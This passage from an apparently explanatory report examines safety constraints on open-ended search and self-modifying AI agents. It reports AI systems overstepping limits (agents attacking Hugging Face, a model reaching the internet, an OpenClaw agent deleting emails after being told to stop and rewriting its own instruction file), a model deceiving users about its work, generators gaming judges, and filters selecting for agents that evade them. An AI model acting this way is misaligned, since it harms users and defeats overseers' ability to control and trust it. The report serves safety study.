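With this method the robot never breaks, but the search can miss valuable behaviors if a hazardous region separates them from the known ones. Engineers with a good simulator could search past that region in simulation and then test x = 9 on the real robot, but they would be relying on the simulator in a region where nobody had checked it.

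### Searches with a minimum requirement

Some constraints improve a search. In a large space, novelty search can keep finding behaviors that are new but useless. Minimal criteria novelty search, introduced in 2010, rewards novelty only in candidates that meet a basic requirement. In two maze experiments, it found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or selection for closeness to the goal.

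*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) evolves mazes and robots together. A maze may reproduce only if some robot can solve it, and a robot only if it can solve some maze. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful robots. POET applies a similar constraint by rejecting new courses that are too easy or too hard, so even the best-known examples of unplanned discovery come from searches that discard many candidates.

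These requirements all concern competence. A robot that can't solve any maze is probably a poor stepping stone, so the search loses little by dropping it. But an agent that gets ahead by blocking its rivals might be an excellent stepping stone. The experiments therefore suggest that a filter need not ruin an open-ended search, but they provide little evidence about how much a safety filter would hinder one.

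A safety requirement such as "never hit a wall" has the practical advantage of being easy to meet at the start, because a robot that stands still meets it. If no candidate in the starting population met the requirement, none would earn a reward and the search would have nothing to guide it. Once robots meet the requirement, the reward for novelty pushes them to find new ways to move without collisions.

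The more serious difficulty is that a filter on reproduction also selects for whatever gets past it, as happened with Ofria's digital organisms. Suppose a filter catches 990 of 1,000 unsafe agents. The ten that survive may share a trait that hides their unsafe behavior, and if their offspring inherit the trait, the filter will catch far fewer than 99% of them. Developers can watch for this with a different safety test that they never use to decide which agents reproduce. If agents keep passing the filter but start to fail the other test, the search is probably selecting for agents that evade the filter.

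### Steering by hand

Woolley and Stanley tested a search guided by people. They recruited six users who knew evolutionary algorithms and asked each to evolve five successful robots for a medium maze and five for a hard one. The screen showed 12 candidates at a time, along with the path each robot took. Users picked the promising ones, then chose ordinary mutation, a short burst of novelty search, or direct optimization towards the exit.

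The table shows the average number of robots that each method had to evaluate, over 30 runs per maze.

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| People guiding the search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Selection for closeness to the exit | 55,066 | Solved in only 4 of 30 runs |
| Reward for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |

Users made only about 30 choices per run, or one for roughly every 230 evaluations, and finished in five to seven minutes on average. They had the advantage of seeing the whole maze. To check how much this mattered, Woolley and Stanley also tested rewarding robots for reaching a series of points along the correct route (the last row of the table). Users still needed less than a third as many evaluations as this method. Woolley and Stanley think users noticed warning signs that are hard to write into a reward, such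 as a robot that loops back on itself before rejoining the route.

The robots' final positions show how the users did it. Far fewer robots ended in the main dead ends than in the other searches, and many clustered at junctions. The users had in effect closed off parts of the space, which made the search faster. Unlike a dead end, though, a tendency to push bystanders aside can't be seen on the screen if the maze has no bystanders. The users were also trying to solve the maze, not to avoid hazards. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest similar experiments to find out whether human choices can make the products of a search safer as well as easier to find.

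The fox, killer-bee and cane-toad cases are also evidence that it is better to steer a population while people still choose which animals breed than to release agents and hope to correct them later. But steering will be harder for many hazards than it was for foxes, because a breeder can tell whether a fox is tame by approaching it.

Human attention is the limiting resource. Woolley and Stanley cite a typical limit of 10 to 20 generations before users of such systems tire. At one choice per 230 evaluations, a search with a billion evaluations would need more than four million choices. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose finding out which kinds of human input have the most effect, and training a model of people's preferences to supply the rest of the input.

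### Models of what people find interesting

OMNI and its successor OMNI-EPIC use a language model in this way to keep agents from training on trivial variations, such as a thousand versions of one obstacle course with slightly different gaps.

This seems to contradict the argument about stepping stones. If the important intermediate results look uninteresting, a judge that imitates human taste will discard them. Woolley and Stanley think people are unusually good at spotting promising stepping stones even without a destination in mind, and their results support this for pictures and mazes. It is less clear that a language model has this talent, or that anyone has it in fields where people have little experience.

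Sheth and colleagues warn that such judges may not match human values, so a system could fill with artifacts that are new but uninformative, misleading or repetitive. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose 1% of proposed tasks are interesting, and the judge accepts 90% of those and 2% of the dull ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, it accepts 900 interesting tasks and 1,980 dull ones, so about 69% of the accepted tasks are dull. If the generator then models new tasks on accepted ones, the errors spread.

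A generator can also exploit the judge. For example, it might describe a task as "crossing a rope bridge in a rising storm" when the code sets the wind speed to zero. A judge that reads only the description will score it highly. If developers reward the generator for the judge's score, they train it to find such mistakes, which is reward hacking by the generator. Sheth and colleagues point to research in which language models learned to mislead their human evaluators, so human judges can be exploited too.

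Developers can reduce the problem by having the judge inspect a recording of the finished task and having people check a random sample of accepted tasks. In the example above, a person who checked 50 would find about 34 dull ones. Neither measure would make the system safe, because an interesting task can still be harmful. For example, the task might be to persuade a simulated bank clerk to reveal a customer's password. A system that must avoid teaching such skills needs a separate judge of harm, which would have its own error rates.

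### Measuring the price of safety

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark that would replace some of this argument with measurement. It would test what they call selective discovery, which means finding the desirable points in a space without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. Their suggested test uses a system that evolves images and keeps a map with a niche for each category of object, where it stores the best image found so far.

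The search algorithm receives a list of desirable niches and a list of undesirable ones. It must reach a high score in every desirable niche without ever producing an image that scores high in an undesirable one, and it controls only which stored images reproduce. For example, flutes might be desirable and rifles undesirable. Both are long and thin, so breeding from flute-like images risks producing a rifle. An algorithm with information about how categories relate might approach flutes through other wind instruments instead. If that works, the ban on rifles resembles the ban on C3, but if every route to flutes passes through rifles, it resembles the ban on C5.

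They also describe a simpler version for novelty search, where the goal is to discover as many new robot behaviors as possible without evaluating any that hit a wall. Researchers would have to report both the number of behaviors found and the number of crashes, because a robot can avoid every crash by never moving. Suppose an unrestricted search finds 500 behaviors with 60 crashes, a search with one safeguard finds 450 with no crashes, and a search with another safeguard finds 40 with no crashes. Both safeguards prevent crashes, but only the first preserves most of the search's discoveries.

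Requiring that a search never cause a catastrophe is a strict standard. A search of 10,000 evaluations has at least a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe only if the chance of one per evaluation is below about 1 in 195,000. By the rule of three, developers would need about 585,000 trials without a catastrophe to establish a rate that low, or 58 times as many as the search itself. They could run that many in a fast simulator, but not with physical robots.

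They also propose testing whether designers can steer a search at all. Researchers would write down an ideal objective exactly, then train a controller to choose the explicit incentives that lead an open-ended system to produce agents that meet it. Nobody can write down real human aims that exactly, but if the controller failed even with an exact objective, designers with vague aims would be unlikely to succeed.

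These were suggestions for future research, and in 2026 Sheth and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to develop safety benchmarks for open-ended systems.

### Constraints on the largest training runs

Companies that train large language models have begun to restrict training for safety, which gives some evidence about the drawbacks of such constraints. Their training runs use reinforcement learning on large collections of tasks and differ from searches like POET, but the restrictions apply at the same points.

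In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company said that stricter security for training environments had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation that it monitors. If the total computation were fixed, a run could take about 83% as many steps. In the maze experiments, the choice of search method made a much larger difference than this reduction would.

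On September 20, a model in training gained limited internet access through a gap in OpenAI's network settings. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

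*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

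The proposed safety case covers how developers train the model to behave well, how they contain it and how they monitor it. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure. A team member who didn't write the case writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The guidelines also call for a plan to pause every affected run if somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

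This procedure would be harder to apply to an open-ended run, because a safety case can become out of date during the run. An argument that the agent can't escape its sandbox would still hold if the tasks changed, but might not if the agent became more capable. The reviewers could instead approve a run within stated limits, such as a list of tools and a maximum score on tests of hacking skill, and require a new safety case whenever the run reached a limit. The search could then proceed freely between reviews, but would have to wait for each one.

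OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a rule about release can do little to hinder the search. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI withheld it from users but hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so the base model remained available as a stepping stone.

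Restrictions on internet access could hinder open-ended training far more. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models with no live internet access. Hughes and colleagues had suggested the internet as a training environment because it keeps growing. Developers could substitute stored copies of websites, but a stored page can't react in a new way when an agent posts a message or places an order. The rule would barely affect an agent that practices mathematics, but it would severely limit one whose new tasks come from interacting with people online.

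OpenAI says its requirements slow its releases. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company has also complained that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it doesn't know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It wants shared standards, including adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, but leaves open how to enforce them. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to safety incidents.

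These reports measure how many weeks and how much computation the constraints add, but not the discoveries lost to them. To find out whether a constraint had prevented a valuable result, a company would have to repeat the run without it, which is practical for a maze or a two-legged walker but hardly for a frontier model.

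## Whether agents that rewrite themselves keep their safeguards

A company can pause a training run because the model has no control over the pause. But some newer agents can edit their own code, instructions or memory, so a safeguard stored in any of these lasts only until the agent changes or removes it. Developers mostly want these agents to get better at some task, and edits made for that purpose can remove a safeguard without anyone intending it.

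### From random mutation to language models

Clune's AI-generating algorithms depend on a search that can improve a complicated design. Random changes to a computer program usually break it, but a language model trained on code can suggest sensible ones. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this development starting with Evolution through Large Models, which used language models in place of random mutation.

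Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) applied a similar idea to agents. An agent here is a language model plus the program around it, including its instructions, its tools and the order in which it does things. In ADAS, an unchanging designer agent writes new agents, scores them on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), and uses the results to write better ones.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, got rid of the fixed designer, so that each agent edits its own code. Clune was one of the senior researchers. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests them instead. It starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, and repeats a loop:

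1. *Choose a parent.* The system picks an agent from its archive, favoring those with high scores and few children. In a simplified version of the rule, an agent's weight is its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children then has a weight of 0.1, and one that scores 40% and has none has a weight of 0.4.
2. *Propose a change.* The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a feature to add.
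3. *Edit.* The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. *Test.* The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. *Keep or discard.* The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The underlying language model never changes. In 80 rounds, the system's best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14% to 38% on 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. On all of Polyglot, the same agent scored 30.7%, against 14.2% for the starting agent. The 30.7% figure is more reliable than the 38%, because the agent was the best of many on those 50 tasks, and its score there was probably due partly to luck.

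Two ablations did worse than the full system. In one, the original agent made all the edits, as in ADAS, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only its latest working version, so one bad edit made later improvements harder. The archive preserved weaker agents that later led to better ones, and the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two edits that lowered the score.

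The improvements also carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the starting agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%. An unsafe feature in the code around a model would presumably carry over too.

### Where the safeguards are

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with limited network access and a strict time limit. They monitored changes to the code, did not use the evolved agents on real projects, and found no evidence of harmful behavior. The agents could not edit the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive. These safeguards should survive self-editing as long as the sandbox holds, because they are outside the code that the agents can change.

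An agent that rewrites itself can remove a safeguard in its own code. The archive's entry test checks whether a child agent can edit code, not whether it is safe. Suppose each edit has an independent 2% chance of removing a rule, such as one that tells the agent to ask before deleting files, and removing the rule doesn't affect the score. The rule then has about a 55% chance of surviving 30 successive edits. If the agent scores higher without the rule, that chance is lower.

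Zhang and colleagues suggest including safety in the score, or building a part that the agent can't modify and that can halt the rest of the agent. The first option depends on a measure that agents can't exploit, but they have reported cases in which agents gamed their scores.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which selects agents to modify based on how well their whole lines of descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its own tools while working on a task. Changing tools mid-task leaves no natural pause to test a change before the agent uses it. In a system called Hyperagents, agents can also edit the procedure that produces their improvements, so developers have fewer fixed places to put a safeguard.

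### Measured losses of safety

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how different kinds of self-improvement affect agents' safety. A coding agent called SE-Agent worked on SWE-bench problems for three rounds and stored the strategies it learned in its memory. A system called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving a programming agent's workflow. The researchers then asked both agents for malicious code. They also tested SEAgent, an unrelated agent that operates a computer and retrains its own model on tasks built around its recent failures. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports SEAgent's rates of unsafe behavior.

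In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether harmless experience alone can make agents less safe. They had agents based on seven language models store notes from ordinary web and household tasks, then gave the agents harmful tasks.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, and medical and financial records. One copy could edit its instructions, memory or tools as it worked, and a paired copy could not. Both then faced new tasks that they could complete without breaking any safety rule.

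| Agent | What it changed | Unsafe result | Without self-modification | With it | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent | Memory | Produces malicious code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 20.0 |
| AFlow | Workflow | Produces malicious code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 28.7 |
| SEAgent | The model itself | Completes an unsafe computer task | 39.5% | 55.3% | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o, web tasks | Memory | Carries out a harmful request | 37% | 50% | 13 |
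| Claude Sonnet 4.5, web tasks | Memory | Carries out a harmful request | 17% | 23% | 6 |
| GPT-4o, household tasks | Memory | Carries out a harmful request | 21.2% | 29.0% | 7.8 |
| SEABench assistants | Instructions, memory or tools | Breaks a safety rule | 24% | 32% | 8 |

AFlow's final workflow shows how an agent can lose a safeguard without any change to its model. The workflow asked the model for three answers and picked one, and it tended to prefer detailed answers even when they were harmful. The share of requests the system refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If the three answers were independent and the system always picked a non-refusal when there was one, it would refuse only when all three answers were refusals, about 4.8% of the time (0.363³). This is close to the observed 5.6%, but the match may be partly luck, since a model's answers to the same request are usually similar.

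Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence about the cause. To check whether longer prompts alone were making the models less safe, they replaced the stored notes with an equal amount of extra instructions. In this version of the web test, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests at the start, 51% with the notes and 38% with the extra instructions, so the content of the notes mattered. The notes described how to get things done and seldom when to stop, and giving the agent more of them at a time made it less safe.

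Part of the increase in unsafe behavior comes from a gain in skill. The researchers examined household cases in which the notes had made Claude Sonnet 4.5 unsafe. In 38.9% of them, the notes had mainly helped the model format its output correctly, so its earlier safety had depended partly on its formatting errors.

In SEABench, Das and colleagues report that the self-modifying assistants failed 43.9% of 720 safety tests and the paired ones failed none. But their pipeline rewrote tasks until it found ones that only the self-modifying assistant failed, so these figures show that such failures occur, but not how common they are. The table includes every version of the tasks that the pipeline tried. Only the self-modifying assistant failed in 514 cases and only the paired one in 242, so some of the difference between any two runs is chance. This comparison still covers tasks that the pipeline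 was revising to provoke failures.

Shao and colleagues found that agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. They didn't compare these agents with ones that write a new tool each time, so we can't tell how much of this comes from reuse and how much from models writing insecure code anyway.

Safety losses also develop at different speeds. Shao and colleagues retrained models on coding problems the models had set themselves, and safety declined gradually over 200 steps. In a simulated customer service job, an agent's behavior was stable for 50 rounds and then suddenly became much worse. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. Each check used only ten test questions, so the timing is uncertain, but a developer who tested at round 50 would have had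 no warning.

Simple fixes partly restored the agents' safeguards. When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its rate of producing malicious code fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the original 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals made agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests.

### How well attested the OpenClaw cases are

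In *Position*, Sheth and colleagues cite two incidents involving OpenClaw as early signs of these problems outside the laboratory. The evidence for one is much better than for the other.

Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, described on X how OpenClaw deleted her emails, in an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Her instruction to wait for approval had worked on a small test inbox. She said it was lost when her much larger real inbox triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the agent's working memory. Her screenshots show the agent continuing after she had told it three times to stop.

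Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that Yue believes compaction was the cause. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* says the outlet could not independently verify what happened to the inbox. The evidence for the incident is therefore a first-hand account with screenshots. Sheth and colleagues state as fact that compaction was the cause, but this is Yue's plausible guess.

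In the other case, an OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to SOUL.md, a text file that helps determine its behavior. Nobody noticed the change in behavior for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues' source is a CrewClaw how-to guide to OpenClaw's permissions, and no independent report of the incident seems to exist.

There is better evidence that this could happen. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that OpenClaw automatically inserts the file SOUL.md into the agent's prompt and that the agent can edit the file. *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user's account, says that OpenClaw updates all seven of its instruction and memory files on its own. *Wayfound* (2026), a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry of add-ons, edits SOUL.md and suggests a daily job, but tells the agent to get the user's approval before scheduling it. ClawHub's review of another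 skill, *Openclaw Soul*, warns that the agent may keep changing its behavior without the user reviewing every change.

Neither incident can show how often agents lose their safeguards in normal use. *Agents of Chaos* notes that there is little evidence about which failures occur when agents run continuously, deal with real people and can modify themselves.

### How open-ended these systems are

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its archive and its tolerance for low-scoring stepping stones from open-ended search, but its benchmark stays the same. Zhang and colleagues say that a system whose tasks evolved along with its agents would be closer to truly open-ended. The Darwin Gödel Machine is much narrower than what Clune proposed in 2019, because it does not change the model's architecture or parameters. It may meet Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness for a while, since its agents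 keep acquiring new features that people can understand, but 80 agents are too few to show that this would continue.

SE-Agent and AFlow also worked on fixed sets of coding problems. SEAgent and the models that set their own problems come closer to open-ended training, but all of them stayed within one kind of work.

These experiments test several of the feared mechanisms. They show that a change which helps with one task can persist and cause harm in another, that an agent can become less safe without an attacker, and that an approval can go out of date. They don't test cases where a generator writes both the tasks and the rewards, or where a search designs the network itself. The size of the losses also may not carry over to open-ended training. Zhao and colleagues attribute the losses to a habit of completing tasks, which a search that rewarded novelty might not encourage. But such a search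 would not protect a safeguard unless it also favored agents that kept it.

There is also little evidence about loops in which agents rewrite themselves without human input. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* describes it as an open question whether such a loop can preserve safety from one cycle to the next.

### Whether an archive makes agents easier to audit

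Zhang and colleagues argue that the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive makes self-modification traceable. Each step changes program code, whereas ordinary training changes a huge number of parameters that nobody can read, and the archive records which agent made each change. An auditor can trace a feature to the edit that introduced it and return to an earlier version. A SWE-bench run produced 80 agents in about two weeks, roughly six a day, so a person could review every edit.

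The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive helps with a problem that Das and colleagues describe. They could attribute a failure to self-modification as a whole, but to attribute it to a particular edit, they would have needed two agents that differed only in that edit. The archive comes close to supplying such pairs, because each child agent is its parent plus one new feature. For example, if an agent had 12 ancestors, and the first seven refused 95% of dangerous requests while the other five refused about 60%, an auditor would start with the edit that produced the eighth.

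Unsafe edits can look harmless even when they are readable. Shao and colleagues said that AFlow's workflow looked harmless, and an auditor who read "ask three times and choose the best answer" would have had little reason to object. One SEABench assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only if the tool's user asked, which is easy to overlook in working code. Auditors therefore need to run safety tests on each version as well as read it.

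Reading an agent's reasoning does not fully replace keeping an archive of its code. A monitor that Das and colleagues built to inspect the written reasoning of one model's assistants caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from edited instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those from edited tools, where the reasoning could look fine even when the tool's code was faulty. An archive of code would help most with edited tools, since an auditor could inspect the tool itself.

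The archive is useful only if somebody looks at it. SOUL.md is plain text, yet two weeks of changes to it went unnoticed, if the CrewClaw account is accurate. Zhang and colleagues also warn that repeated self-modification could make the code too complex to understand.

The traceability they describe also depends on the language model staying frozen. They hope that future versions will rewrite their own training scripts and update the model. The archive would still show which script produced which model, but the most important changes would be in the parameters, where an auditor can't read them.
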